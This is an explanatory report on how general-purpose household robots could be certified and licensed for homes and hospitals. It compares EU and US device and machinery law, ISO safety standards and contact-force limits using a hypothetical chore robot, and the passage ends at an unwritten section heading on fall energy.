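# Certification and licensing of general-purpose robots in homes and hospitals

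## How products are certified and what a general-purpose robot changes

Certification is a statement, usually by an independent body, that a product's design meets specified requirements. In Europe, lifts, gas boilers and heart valves go through some form of it. Certification developed around products with a stated use and a fixed design. A lift, for example, carries people between floors and, apart from wear, stays the same after an inspector examines it.

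A general-purpose robot is hard to certify this way. It is a mobile robot with one or more arms, sold to do many different tasks. A learned controller, which is software that engineers train instead of writing rules for, turns camera images, other sensor data and instructions into movement. The maker can replace this software over the internet after the robot is sold, and the robot may also learn things by itself. It is unclear what a certificate still assures after either kind of change.

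### Robots in homes and hospitals in late 2026

The available counts cover humanoids, robots of roughly human shape, which only partly overlap with general-purpose robots. The research firm Counterpoint put humanoid shipments at more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first three quarters combined, according to the trade site HumanoidMegaHub. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues.

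Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 humanoids went into service worldwide in 2025 but that only a number in the low thousands were doing useful work. Most of the rest were bought for entertainment, he told Bloomberg in an interview cited in Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). The Chinese company Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, while the American companies Figure and Agility shipped about 150 each, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

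Homes account for a small part of this. The best-known home model is NEO, from 1X, a company that began in Norway and builds its robots in California. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) gave the price as $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment. Customers reserved 10,000 in the first five days, a full year's production, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026). In April 2026, 1X was sending new robots first to its own staff, who were testing them at home, and promising to start shipping to customers before the end of the year.

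A person does much of what 1X's robot NEO appears to do. Around the launch in October 2025, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO and saw it load forks into a dishwasher, wipe a table, fold her sweater and fetch water from the refrigerator. A 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset was steering it through all of these chores, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра. The company is open about this. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that operators will do a large share of the early work, and the first buyers must accept that an employee will see their home through the robot's cameras. The owner books a session in an app, the operator does the chore with the robot's arms, and the session becomes a training example. Stern's visit was more than a year ago, so it shows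 what the first customers ordered but is a poor guide to how much NEO can do alone today.

The clearest case of paid work in strangers' homes is a cleaning service in San Francisco. Tau Robotics started it in July 2026 as a pilot open to 1,000 households, charging $30 an hour and using robots that cost $50,000 each to make, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. Alex Koch, Tau's chief executive, said in KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* that a human operator and AI control each robot jointly. The robots vacuum, wipe counters and empty the trash. They do not go near ladders, biohazards, medication or cash, and an adult has to stay home for the whole visit, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. These limits are Tau's service policy, and nothing in the robot's construction would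 stop it from picking up a pill bottle.

Other companies have announced trials, but none of their plans would put thousands of robots to work in homes. Figure planned to put a small number of robots into homes during 2026 and count how often a person had to step in, according to *Figure's General Purpose Robot*, an enthusiastic newsletter from Metatrends. The American start-up Sunday planned a test with early users for late 2026, according to Sacra's *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*. In China, GigaAI intended to place 100 humanoids in Wuhan households for free in the autumn, according to the news story *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026).

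Figure's intervention count would be useful because the public evidence on autonomy is weak. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked the labels on ten videos from robot makers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, were labeled as showing a robot acting by itself. One had a partial label, five had none, and Token Runner could not check the last.

Hospitals mostly use narrower machines. A surgeon steers the arms of a surgical robot, which stays beside the operating table. Moxi, made by the American company Diligent Robotics, is closer to a general-purpose robot. It has wheels and one arm and carries medicines, samples and supplies between departments, but its use can still be described in one sentence. Counterpoint does not list hospitals among the places that drove its growth figures, and Metatrends presents them as a market that will open once a robot can cope with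 any home. The hospital cases below therefore mostly concern purchases that have not yet happened.

### From hazard to CE mark

The European procedure is the easiest to follow step by step, and much of its vocabulary recurs in other countries.

In a risk assessment, the maker first sets down the machine's limits, which cover what it is for, who will use it, where, and what misuse a sensible person could foresee. The maker then lists the hazards within those limits, estimates the risk from each and reduces the risks that are too high. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as the boiling water in a kettle that a robot is carrying across a kitchen. Risk combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. A scald is severe, and its likelihood depends on the robot's grip, the floor and whether a toddler is nearby.

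The maker applies remedies in a set order. First come changes to the design, such as a weaker motor or a hand that can only hold a kettle with a locking lid. Next come protective measures, including safety functions, which are meant to prevent or reduce harm, for example by stopping the robot when a person is too close. Warnings and instructions come last because people ignore them. The maker then checks for hazards again, since a remedy can create a new one, such as when a two-legged robot stops mid-stride to avoid a person and falls on them.

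All of this depends on the first step, writing down what the product is for. This can take just a minute for a bread slicer, but for a robot that takes spoken requests, the list of uses has no natural end. The assessment may therefore miss hazards that come from unlisted uses.

The law sets broad requirements, such as that a machine must be stable or must not crush anyone. Standards turn these into criteria a laboratory can measure, and the main ones for robots come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Following a standard is usually voluntary. But when the European Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A maker without a suitable standard has to build its own case that its product meets the requirements. Makers of humanoid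 robots face this problem now. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the adaptation of key safety standards was lagging behind the technology. Most of the research dealt with physical safety, and much less with standards.

Conformity assessment is the EU procedure by which the maker, alone or with an independent body, shows that a product meets the law. The maker gathers the risk assessment, drawings and test results into a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. By applying the mark, the maker takes responsibility for the claim that the product meets the law. Buyers often mistake the mark for official approval.

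### Who makes the decision

The strength of a CE mark as evidence depends on who assessed the product before the maker applied the mark. For most machinery, the maker does the assessment itself without outside review, keeps the file ready for inspectors and declares the result. This is cheap and quick, and it leaves the judgement to the people who know the machine best and have most to gain from a favourable result.

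For some products, the law requires an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. In a type examination, the notified body studies the technical file, examines a specimen and issues a certificate for the type, meaning the design that the specimen represents. It does not examine each later robot. The maker declares that those robots conform to the type, and must tell the notified body about changes that could affect the result. The notified body's number appears beside the CE mark only if the body also checks production, so buyers often cannot tell from the mark that a type examination took place.

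When a product needs government approval before sale, a public authority makes the decision instead of the maker or a private examiner. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, decides whether the riskiest medical devices may be sold. Whether a product needs approval does not depend on risk alone. In the European Union a public authority has to approve a new car model, while in the United States carmakers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, even though the cars are much the same.

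A licence is permission from a public authority to sell, operate or perform something. The authority can withdraw it or limit it, for example to one city, daylight hours or fifty vehicles. The other three decisions are based mainly on a product's design before it reaches anyone, whereas a licensing authority also assesses conduct and continues to do so after granting the licence.

These decisions differ in who makes them and how thorough the assessment is, but they share the assumption that the unit in use matches the assessed design. A unit is presumed to meet the requirements because the design meets them and the unit is a copy of that design. Examiners spend nearly all their effort on the first claim. For a boiler, decent factory control and regular maintenance are enough to ensure the second. Even a licence to operate a machine normally specifies a model or configuration. Licences for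 people are the exception, since people expect a nurse's practice to change over a thirty-year career.

### Three ways a robot departs from the assessed design

Some notation helps show where the second step fails. A learned controller can be written as *a* = *f*(*θ*, *x*), where *x* is the input (camera images, other sensor readings and instructions), *a* is the resulting action, and *θ* is the set of parameters, often billions of numbers, fixed by training. An examiner tests one setting of the parameters, *θ*₀, on a limited set of inputs. The result applies to a robot in someone's kitchen only if the robot still runs on *θ*₀ and receives inputs there that are reasonably like those in the test.

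The maker can send an update, which replaces *θ*₀ in every robot at once. Updates are part of what the customer pays for. 1X said at launch that NEO would gain abilities with every software update, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. An engineer can often trace which functions a change to hand-written software affects, but retraining can shift many parameters together. A change meant to improve towel folding may therefore also alter how the robot moves near stairs, and only testing will reveal it. Each update has a date and a version number, and all the robots that installed it are still alike, so an examiner could examine the new version once for all of them.

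Learning on the device removes that advantage. If a robot adjusts its own parameters from what happens in its owner's home, *θ* drifts separately in each unit, and after a year ten robots of one model have ten different controllers. The type certificate no longer describes any of them. In milder forms of such learning the robot only stores something like a map of the flat, while in stronger forms the controller itself changes. The learning from NEO's training sessions seems to go through the company and return to homes as an update, rather than happen on the device, since Børnich says 1X needs customers' data to improve the product. That difference matters a good deal to an examiner but hardly at all to the owner, because the robot can do something new either way.

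New instructions or surroundings can produce untested behaviour even when the software has not changed. In that case *θ* still equals *θ*₀, but *x* is outside the set that the examiner tried. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that Erikk Cass of iMerit describes homes as full of children, pets, clutter, half-hidden objects and shifting light. iMerit supplies training data, so it has an interest in the point. Suppose a home holds 200 kinds of object, and the robot can do 30 things with each in any of 50 places. That makes 300,000 combinations, and trying each one once, at a minute apiece, would take about 208 days without a pause, even before accounting for children or pets. Examiners can therefore test only a sample, and the owner is free to ask for something outside it. This is also the hardest departure to notice afterwards,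 because the version number is right and every file on the robot matches the certified copy.

When a remote operator steers the robot, the controller's output partly or wholly reflects that person's judgement. A clean record over thousands of such hours is evidence about the person, the video link and the mechanical parts, but it provides little evidence about *f*. If an update later gives the same chore to the controller, the earlier record doesn't cover the controller's work, even though the task and the robot's appearance are unchanged.

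### The example robot

This report uses a hypothetical robot to compare different countries' rules on the same facts. The robot weighs 30 kg, has two arms and runs on a learned controller. Its maker sells it for household chores and updates its software every month, so one robot would run about 120 versions over a ten-year service life.

One of these updates teaches the robot to help a person stand up from a chair, without any change to the hardware. Before the update, firm contact with a person was a fault that the robot had to avoid or cut short. The new task requires such contact, and letting go at the wrong moment is dangerous. The robot's low weight also becomes a risk, because it makes the robot easier to tip. NEO weighs 30 kg, about half as much as its competitors, which Компьютерра describes as a deliberate choice to protect children and pets. At that weight, it presses on the floor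 with a force of only about 294 newtons. If its base reaches 20 cm in front of its centre of mass and someone pulls horizontally on its hand at a height of one metre, it starts to tip at about 59 newtons, roughly the weight of a 6 kg object. A frail adult getting out of an armchair can easily pull harder than that. The robot can resist more by leaning back or stepping, but then the person's safety depends on the learned controller doing so in time.

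A hospital then buys ten units, mainly for the chair. They are the same model that people use at home, with the same software and CE mark.

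## Intended use and the choice of rules for a robot with many uses

The hospital's ten robots are identical to the ones in people's homes, but a different law may apply to them because product law classifies machines partly by their intended use. A motorised arm sold to stir soup is a kitchen appliance, while the same arm sold to feed people who cannot lift a spoon is a medical device. Intended use is obvious for most products but not for a general-purpose robot, and it determines who assesses the robot and what evidence the maker has to produce.

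### The maker's words

The European Union regulates medical devices under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the MDR. A medical device is an article that its maker intends for a listed medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease, or treating or compensating for an injury or disability. The intended purpose is the use that the maker states on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and sales statements, and in the clinical evaluation, which is the maker's review of the evidence that the device is safe and works.

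The American definition is similar. The statute quoted in the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) defines a device as a product intended to diagnose disease or other conditions, to treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or any function of the body. But American regulators can look beyond the maker's words to establish intent. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) bases intended use on the "objective intent" of the people responsible for the label. Evidence of that intent includes their claims, the product's design, and the circumstances of its sale, such as the seller's knowledge that customers use it for something the label leaves out.

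Machinery law adds a second concept, reasonably foreseeable misuse. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from January 2027. It defines intended use as use according to the instructions. The maker must also plan for misuse that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour", such as a child riding on the robot's base. The design has to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk, so a warning in the manual is not enough on its own.

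Foreseeable misuse adds to the hazards the maker must protect against, but it does not change which law applies to the robot. Even before the update, a frail owner might have grabbed the example robot's hand to get out of an armchair. Machinery law required the maker to account for that possibility, but it did not make the robot a medical device, because the maker had never claimed that the robot could help anyone stand.

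Which law applies therefore depends largely on the maker's wording. If the release note for the update reads "helps you out of a deep sofa", it describes a convenience, and the robot arguably stays outside device law in Europe. If the note for the same software reads "helps people with weak legs to stand", the robot compensates for a disability and becomes a medical device.

This freedom has limits. If a salesperson emails the hospital to recommend the robot for patients recovering from hip surgery, the email counts towards the intended purpose under the MDR as a sales statement. In the United States, a maker that trained the robot for this use and knowingly sold ten of them to a hospital for it would struggle to deny intending that use, even if the label never mentioned patients. The American rule protects a firm whose only link to an unapproved use is knowing that health professionals use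 its device that way, but it covers only products already lawfully sold as devices, so it does not help the maker of a household robot. A dealer who buys household robots and resells them for patient care has to supply labelling for the new use.

When it is unclear whether a product is a medical device, national authorities in the EU decide case by case, and the European Commission can settle a case for the whole Union. Until it does, the same robot could be classed as a medical device in one member state and as ordinary machinery in another.

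### Seven tasks, from linen to falls

Robots that are not medical devices fall into different legal categories in Europe and the United States. In the United States, a medical device is generally not a "consumer product" for the Consumer Product Safety Commission, so a home robot is usually one or the other. A robot that only hospitals buy is workplace equipment if it is not a medical device.

The EU's Machinery Regulation can cover consumer products, but it excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment rules cover them. The regulation gives a washing machine with Wi-Fi as an example. A connected robot that only did laundry might also be excluded, since the regulation does not define "household appliance". But a maker that also sells the robot to hospitals can hardly claim that it intends the robot for domestic use.

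The table classifies each task as if it were the only one for which the maker sold the robot.

| Task | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying linen | Machinery in a hospital; perhaps a household appliance at home | Workplace equipment in a hospital; consumer product at home |
| Delivering medicines on a ward | Machinery | Workplace equipment |
| Reminding someone to take a pill | Not a medical device if it is a general reminder; arguably one if sold to support treatment | Possibly a device, but the FDA does not enforce the device rules |
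| Handing over the pill | Medical device if the robot administers the medicine; otherwise as for linen | Probably a device if the robot manages prescribed doses |
| Steadying a walking patient | Medical device and machinery | Device |
| Lifting a patient | Medical device and machinery | Device |
| Detecting a fall | Medical device if sold to monitor or predict disease | Probably a device on a ward; unclear at home |

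**Linen and medicine deliveries.** Carrying linen has no medical purpose, even in a hospital. The MDR states that general-purpose software is not a medical device even when a hospital uses it. The FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* also lists programs that automate office work in health care, such as billing. Both apply to robots only by analogy, though the analogy is close.

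Delivery robots already work in hospitals on this basis. Diligent Robotics sells Moxi for logistics, not treatment. This market practice carries less weight than a ruling, but it fits both definitions. It also shows that classification does not depend on the size of the risk, since a robot that brings the wrong drug to a ward could contribute to a death. But if the maker sold such a robot specifically to carry one model of infusion pump beside a walking patient, it might count as an accessory to a medical device, and the MDR covers accessories too.

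The FDA says that software that tracks medicines and gives reminders set by the user may be a medical device, but that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software. Its policy is generally the same for software that helps patients manage their own condition without suggesting a treatment. The MDR definition has no such middle category. A robot that reads out calendar entries has a general purpose, even if one of the entries is about a pill. A maker that advertises the robot as a way to keep heart patients on their treatment is much closer to claiming a medical purpose.

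Handing over the pill is harder to classify. The MDR covers devices intended to administer a medicine, but it does not define "administer". A robot that chooses the drug, dose and time for someone with dementia is doing what a nurse does when administering medicine, whereas one that brings a bottle on request is only fetching it. An American precedent, section 880.6315 of the federal device rules, covers systems that store a patient's prescribed medicines, announce when they are due and release them into a tray. A robot that did all this but used its hand instead of a tray would be hard to distinguish from such a system. Tau's cleaning service in San Francisco avoids the question by keeping its robots away from medication.

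The Luxembourg government page *Medical devices* (santesecu.public.lu) gives crutches and wheelchairs as examples of medical devices. A robot sold to steady patients who have trouble walking does the same job as a crutch. Its maker might argue that the robot only prevents falls, since the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) lists preventing disease as a medical purpose but not preventing injury. That argument could work for a moving handrail sold to healthy people, but it is weak for a robot on a ward, where patients need the support because they are ill or disabled.

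US regulations classify mechanical walkers as medical devices (section 890.3825). The FDA chooses not to regulate low-risk products whose makers claim only that they improve general mobility, but this policy does not cover products claimed to restore a function impaired by disease. A 30 kg robot that tips over when someone pulls on its hand would be hard to classify as low risk, whatever its maker claimed. A robot that is not low risk falls outside the policy, but it is a device only if it meets the statutory definition.

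The rules for lifting are clearer. Section 880.5510 covers battery-powered patient lifts, and European makers sell patient hoists as medical devices. The Machinery Regulation also requires a stricter assessment for equipment that lifts people, but only where they could fall more than three metres. That threshold excludes falls from a bed, which can break a patient's hip. The example robot's new skill, helping a person out of a chair, is between steadying and lifting because the person still carries part of their own weight.

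**Falls.** A robot that detects its owner on the floor and phones her daughter resembles a burglar alarm, since a fall is not itself a disease or injury, though it may be a sign or cause of one. If the maker sells the same function to monitor people with epilepsy, or to predict falls in people with Parkinson's disease, it has a medical purpose under the MDR. In the United States, the FDA does not enforce the device rules against apps that let a user make an emergency call or a carer send an alert. A person starts each of those alerts, whereas the robot would detect the fall and send the alert automatically. The nearest hospital precedent is the bed-patient monitor, which sounds an alarm when a patient tries to leave the bed and is a device under section 880.2400.

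### When a robot is both machinery and a medical device

A robot that steadies patients can be both a medical device and machinery under European law. The Machinery Regulation does not apply to risks covered by a more specific EU law, but it still applies to the product's other risks. Under Article 1(12) of the MDR, a medical device that is also machinery must meet the machinery requirements for any relevant hazard on which they are more specific than the MDR's own. The article refers to the 2006 Machinery Directive, but references to a replaced EU law normally carry over to the new one.

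If its maker sells the example robot for helping disabled people to stand, the robot therefore has to satisfy medical device law, which includes evidence of benefit to patients. It must also meet the detailed machinery requirements, such as the rule that nothing it holds may fall or fly out. Someone has to compare the two sets of requirements hazard by hazard to find out which is more specific, and neither law provides this comparison.

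Article 1(3) of the MDR probably does not apply to a robot that has a medical purpose and also folds towels, although its wording seems to fit. It requires devices with both a medical and a non-medical purpose to meet the requirements for each, but the non-medical purposes it refers to are those of products such as coloured contact lenses, which the MDR regulates because they resemble medical devices.

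The standards also separate medical robots from other service robots. ISO 13482 is the safety standard for service robots, meaning robots that work outside industry. The draft of its second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), excludes robots that are medical devices. By mid-2026 the revision was a final draft awaiting approval, and ISO still described it as not intended for medical applications. The most likely reason is that medical electrical equipment has its own family of standards, including IEC 80601-2-78 for rehabilitation robots. Medical device law also accepts some risks in exchange for a benefit to the patient, a trade-off that hardly arises for a robot that carries laundry.

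The example robot falls on both sides of this division. The draft also applies to robots with several intended uses if one of those uses is within its scope. Household chores are within it, so the standard seems to cover the robot, but the chair skill makes the robot a medical device, which the standard excludes. The sensible reading is that the standard covers the chores and the maker must follow other rules for the chair skill, even though the same arms and learned controller do both.

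### Can a robot that does anything have an intended use?

So far each task has had a clear statement of purpose behind it. Makers of general-purpose robots would rather advertise a robot that does whatever the owner asks, and this gives rise to an argument that such a robot cannot be certified at all:

1. A certificate covers a product for its intended use.
2. An intended use must be specific, because the maker works out the hazards from it.
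3. A general-purpose robot has no specific use, since its owner can ask it for anything.
4. Therefore there is no intended use for which anyone could certify it.

The Machinery Regulation gives some support to the demand for specificity. It defines machinery as linked parts joined "for a specific application", which a recital explains as the well-defined operations the maker designed the product to perform. On a strict reading, a general-purpose robot would not be machinery. It would not be "partly completed machinery" either, since that category is for assemblies meant only to go into another machine. Machinery law would then not cover the most versatile machines.

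That cannot be what the legislators meant. Their reasons for the new regulation include machines that learn new actions and work in unstructured surroundings. The regulation also has a section on combined machinery, which carries out several different operations, so "specific" need not mean a single application.

The claim that the robot has no specific use is even weaker, because its intended use is what the maker designed and sold it to do, not everything an owner may ask for. The example robot has a limited reach, a maximum load and a finite set of trained and tested skills, all of which its maker can write down. If the maker instead advertises that the robot can do "anything", the problem is that the risk assessment is unfinished.

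The argument raises a real difficulty, and its effect depends on the law. Under machinery law, a vague purpose makes the maker's job harder, because more kinds of use become foreseeable. Under device law, vagueness can help the maker, since a robot with no stated medical purpose is usually not a device. Once the robot is a device in the United States, vagueness becomes a problem again, because nobody can write complete directions for a robot intended for any use. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* requires directions that let a layperson use a device safely for its intended purposes, and directions can be inadequate if they omit some of those purposes.

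### Four replies, tested on the example robot

Under a **whitelist of tasks**, the maker lists the permitted tasks and the robot refuses all others. If the example robot has 40 chores on its list, an examiner has a finite set of tasks to assess. The refusals also help to meet the requirement that the design prevent dangerous abnormal use. The chair skill stays off the list until someone has assessed it.

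The tasks on a whitelist are hard to define precisely. "Carry an object to another room" covers a towel, a kettle and a baby. A robot that refuses to hand out medicine may still bring "the white bottle from the shelf", so the whitelist's effectiveness depends on how well the controller recognises what it is being asked to do. The whitelist also does not protect an owner who leans on the robot while it is carrying laundry, because leaning is not a task she has requested. The maker has to deal with that risk through the robot's stability.

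**Certification per task** gives each skill its own assessment instead of one certificate for the whole machine. This would let the chair skill go through medical device law while towel folding stays outside it. The FDA already sorts software function by function in a similar way. Industrial robotics offers another precedent, since ISO 10218-1 treats the robot arm as partly completed machinery, while ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second part of the same standard, covers the finished application with its tools and surroundings.

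Treating each use separately works in a factory because an integrator, the firm that installs the robot, assesses the arm, the gripper and the job together. Homes have no integrator. The skills of a learned controller are also hard to separate, since retraining it for one can alter the others. Skills can also be combined, so 40 chores make 780 pairs. Adding the skill of helping someone out of a chair creates 40 more, such as helping someone up while holding a hot drink.

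A certificate for the whole machine still makes sense for hazards that do not depend on the task, such as battery fires, trapped fingers and a faulty emergency stop, because assessing them 41 times would be wasteful. Certification per task is better justified only for skills that introduce a new kind of hazard, as the chair skill does because a person's balance depends on it. Even then, the certificate must name the software version that the examiner tested.

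**Certification per environment.** The certificate could instead specify where the robot may work. The ISO committee draft *Robotics — Safety requirements* already separates industrial environments, where public access is restricted or barred, from service robotics, which can involve people of any age or ability. This approach is promising for the hospital because it can keep the ten robots on one ward with level floors and trained staff, and an examiner can visit that ward.

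Limiting the robot's environment is far less useful at home, where the maker controls neither the floor nor the visitors. Even a well-kept ward contains drip lines, wet floors and confused patients. The limit reduces the variety of situations the controller must handle, but someone still has to test whether the robot can hold a falling adult. The environment also doesn't determine which law applies, since a robot sold to help disabled people stand is a medical device in a living room as much as on a ward.

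**Liability for foreseeable use.** The last reply is to hold the maker liable for harm from any use it should have foreseen, rather than list uses in advance. This covers cases that no examiner thought of. If the owner pulled herself up on the example robot before the update and it fell on her, the maker could not simply point out that standing up was not on the list of chores, because it should have foreseen that people grab whatever is within reach when they lose their balance.

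Compensation comes only after an injury, and a young company may not have the money to pay it. The MDR partly addresses this by requiring makers of medical devices to have enough financial cover for their potential liability. Liability gives a maker a reason to test the robot's skill at helping patients stand up from a chair, but it gives the hospital no evidence that the maker has tested it well before the first patient uses it. For that, the hospital would need an assessment of the skill on the robot's software version and for the hospital's own patients, and the skill would have to be switched off in every robot outside those conditions.

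## Contact, falls and force limits in the ISO robot safety standards

An examiner assessing the robot's chair skill needs measurable criteria, such as how hard the robot may press on a person and what it must do if a sensor fails. Makers look for these criteria in the ISO robot standards. ISO has force limits for a factory robot that bumps into an adult worker, but no comparable limits for a child or a frail patient. There is also no agreed way to certify that a walking robot will stop without falling over.

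### Which standard covers a walking robot at home

ISO sorts robots mainly by where they work, and the closest match for a household robot is ISO 13482. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), focuses on mobile servant robots, which fetch and carry; physical assistant robots, which support a user's own movements; and robots that carry people. The example robot starts out as a mobile servant, but the downloaded update that teaches it to help people out of chairs also makes it a physical assistant.

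ISO marked the 2014 edition for revision in 2021. National standards bodies voted on a draft of the second edition in autumn 2024. That draft sets no requirements for carrying people, although the first edition includes person carriers. According to ISO records, the final draft has been waiting for formal approval since 24 July 2025. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots already in use, still listed the 2014 edition as the existing standard in September 2026. There is no sign that ISO has published the second edition since.

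ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. ISO published the revised version in early 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the 2011 edition and finds a longer list of exclusions, which now names healthcare robots, service robots that interact with the public, consumer products for the home and equipment for lifting people. Any one of these would exclude the example robot. The standard still matters to household robots because it contains the best-known limits on contact force.

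ISO is also writing a standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (25785-1), for robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. According to the proposal, which the British trade association MTA circulated for comment in 2025, existing standards left such robots out. The standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply in industry. The new standard was a working draft in June 2025 and had become a committee draft by June 2026, with several stages still ahead. The text excludes household use, for which it refers readers to ISO 13482. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so it would not cover a factory humanoid that an employee steers throughout.

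The fourth text, ISO 25874, would collect safety requirements common to service and industrial robots. It reached its second working draft in April 2026, according to ISO. It excludes medical robots, the lifting of people, and robots that ISO 13482 or ISO 10218 covers.

| Standard | Robots covered | Latest known status | A walking robot at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Current edition | In scope |
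| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots outside industry and medicine | Final draft, awaiting approval | In scope |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their applications | Published | Excluded |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing industrial robots | Committee draft | Excluded |
| ISO 25874 | Robots that the other standards leave out | Second working draft | Excluded as long as ISO 13482 covers it |

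ISO 13482 is therefore the right standard for a walking household robot, but it does not cover such a robot fully. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* ranks stability as the first safety concern for humanoids and finds that no current standard fully addresses the risks of dynamic balance. The maker could borrow methods from ISO 25785-1 once ISO publishes it, but would have to justify them itself, because the presumption of conformity would not apply outside that standard's scope.

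### How hard a robot may touch a person

Speed and separation monitoring keeps a moving robot away from people by slowing or stopping it as they approach. Power and force limiting allows contact but requires the robot to be too slow, light or soft to hurt anyone. A robot that helps people out of chairs needs force limits because it has to touch them.

The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO issued in 2016 and makers treated as supplementary guidance. ISO has now absorbed it into ISO 10218-2. Hartmann and colleagues found that the values for 29 body regions carried over unchanged. These values are in an annex that ISO labels informative, meaning guidance, but the main text refers to it and requires whoever installs the robot to measure contact forces and pressures.

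The specification distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps a part of the body, such as a hand against a worktop. In transient contact, the robot strikes a part that can recoil. The force limit for the chest is 140 newtons in quasi-static contact and 280 newtons in transient contact.

To turn a force into a speed limit, the specification treats the body as a spring:

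*F*² / 2*k* = ½ *μv*², where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*(person) + 1/*m*(robot)

The left side is the energy stored in a spring of stiffness *k* when the force reaches *F*. The right side is the energy that a collision at relative speed *v* puts into the spring. This energy is calculated with the reduced mass *μ*, which is smaller than either mass, because the person moves back and part of the energy remains as movement.

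For the chest, the specification gives a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kg, which is the mass of the part of the body that moves with the chest. The energy limit is 280² / (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules. With a 30 kg robot, the reduced mass is 40 × 30 / 70, or about 17 kg. Solving for *v* gives about 0.43 metres per second, roughly a third of walking speed. At that speed, the blow would press the chest in by about 11 mm.

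This applies when the whole robot moves towards someone. If only its arm moves, much less mass is involved, so the arm can move fairly quickly even though the robot has to travel slowly. For a fixed robot, the specification counts the load plus half the mass of the moving parts. On that basis, a 3 kg arm holding a 1 kg pan could swing at about 1.15 metres per second.

Soft covers also help, because they act as a second spring. Padding as soft as the chest would double the energy limit and raise the permitted travelling speed to about 0.6 metres per second, as long as the impact did not flatten it completely. But most humanoids have hard shells. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) collected data on more than 160 models for a study group at the engineering association IEEE, and all except those from 1X and Clone had shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard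 plastic. A shell with sharp corners can also exceed the separate pressure limit while the total force is still low.

This kind of evidence can remain valid after a software update. The calculation depends on mass, padding and top speed, and the learned controller affects only top speed. If separate software caps the speed and the monthly update doesn't change that software, an examiner's measurements remain valid even if the robot behaves differently. They become invalid if the update lets the robot carry heavier loads or pick up a new tool, such as a knife.

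### Whether limits for workers suit children and patients

Unlike the force limits, the pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, according to the notes in ISO/TS 15066. Researchers pressed a small metal surface against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person began to feel pain. ISO set the limit for each point at the 75th percentile of the readings. About three quarters of the readings were lower, so many people would feel some pain at the limit.

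The force limits, including 280 newtons for the chest, are based on a review of 188 earlier sources. They are meant to keep any injury less severe than a bruise. ISO doubled the limits for brief blows because other studies had found that people tolerate at least twice as much force when contact is short.

This evidence is limited even for healthy adults. ISO/TS 15066 describes the Mainz results as a single study in a field with little research. Two years earlier, ISO had noted in the scope of ISO 13482 that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised pain or injury limits for impacts.

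The formula can mislead when applied to a child. If the maker changes only the person's mass, using 20 kg for a six-year-old, the permitted speed rises from 0.43 to 0.51 metres per second because a lighter body moves back more easily. Allowing a robot to hit children faster than adults would be unacceptable. The formula also needs a force limit and a stiffness for a child's chest, but ISO/TS 15066 has neither, and repeating the Mainz experiment on six-year-olds to obtain them would be hard to justify.

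Robots also hit children on different parts of the body than adults. A gripper moving 75 cm above the floor hits an adult's thigh, for which the specification allows a brief force of 440 newtons. At the same height it hits a two-year-old's head, and the specification gives no permissible value for a moving blow to the skull or face. *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* (Ulanoff, June 2026) describes footage of a humanoid accidentally kicking a child in the chest, a kick that would probably have hit an adult's leg. One video cannot show how often this happens, but it illustrates why limits for each body region cannot simply be carried over from a workplace without children.

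Pain is an unreliable sign of injury in frail people. Someone with osteoporosis may break a rib at a force that would only bruise a healthy adult, and someone with nerve damage may feel nothing. A patient in bed or an armchair cannot step back, so a blow can turn into trapping, and the force limit for trapping is half the limit for a blow.

A maker can choose lower limits. The permitted speed is proportional to the force, so halving the force limit to 140 newtons also halves the speed, to about 0.21 metres per second. The robot would then need 23 seconds to cross a five-metre room. An owner might tolerate that in a robot that tidies up overnight, but it would be of little use on a ward where a patient is already trying to stand.

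### The energy of a fall

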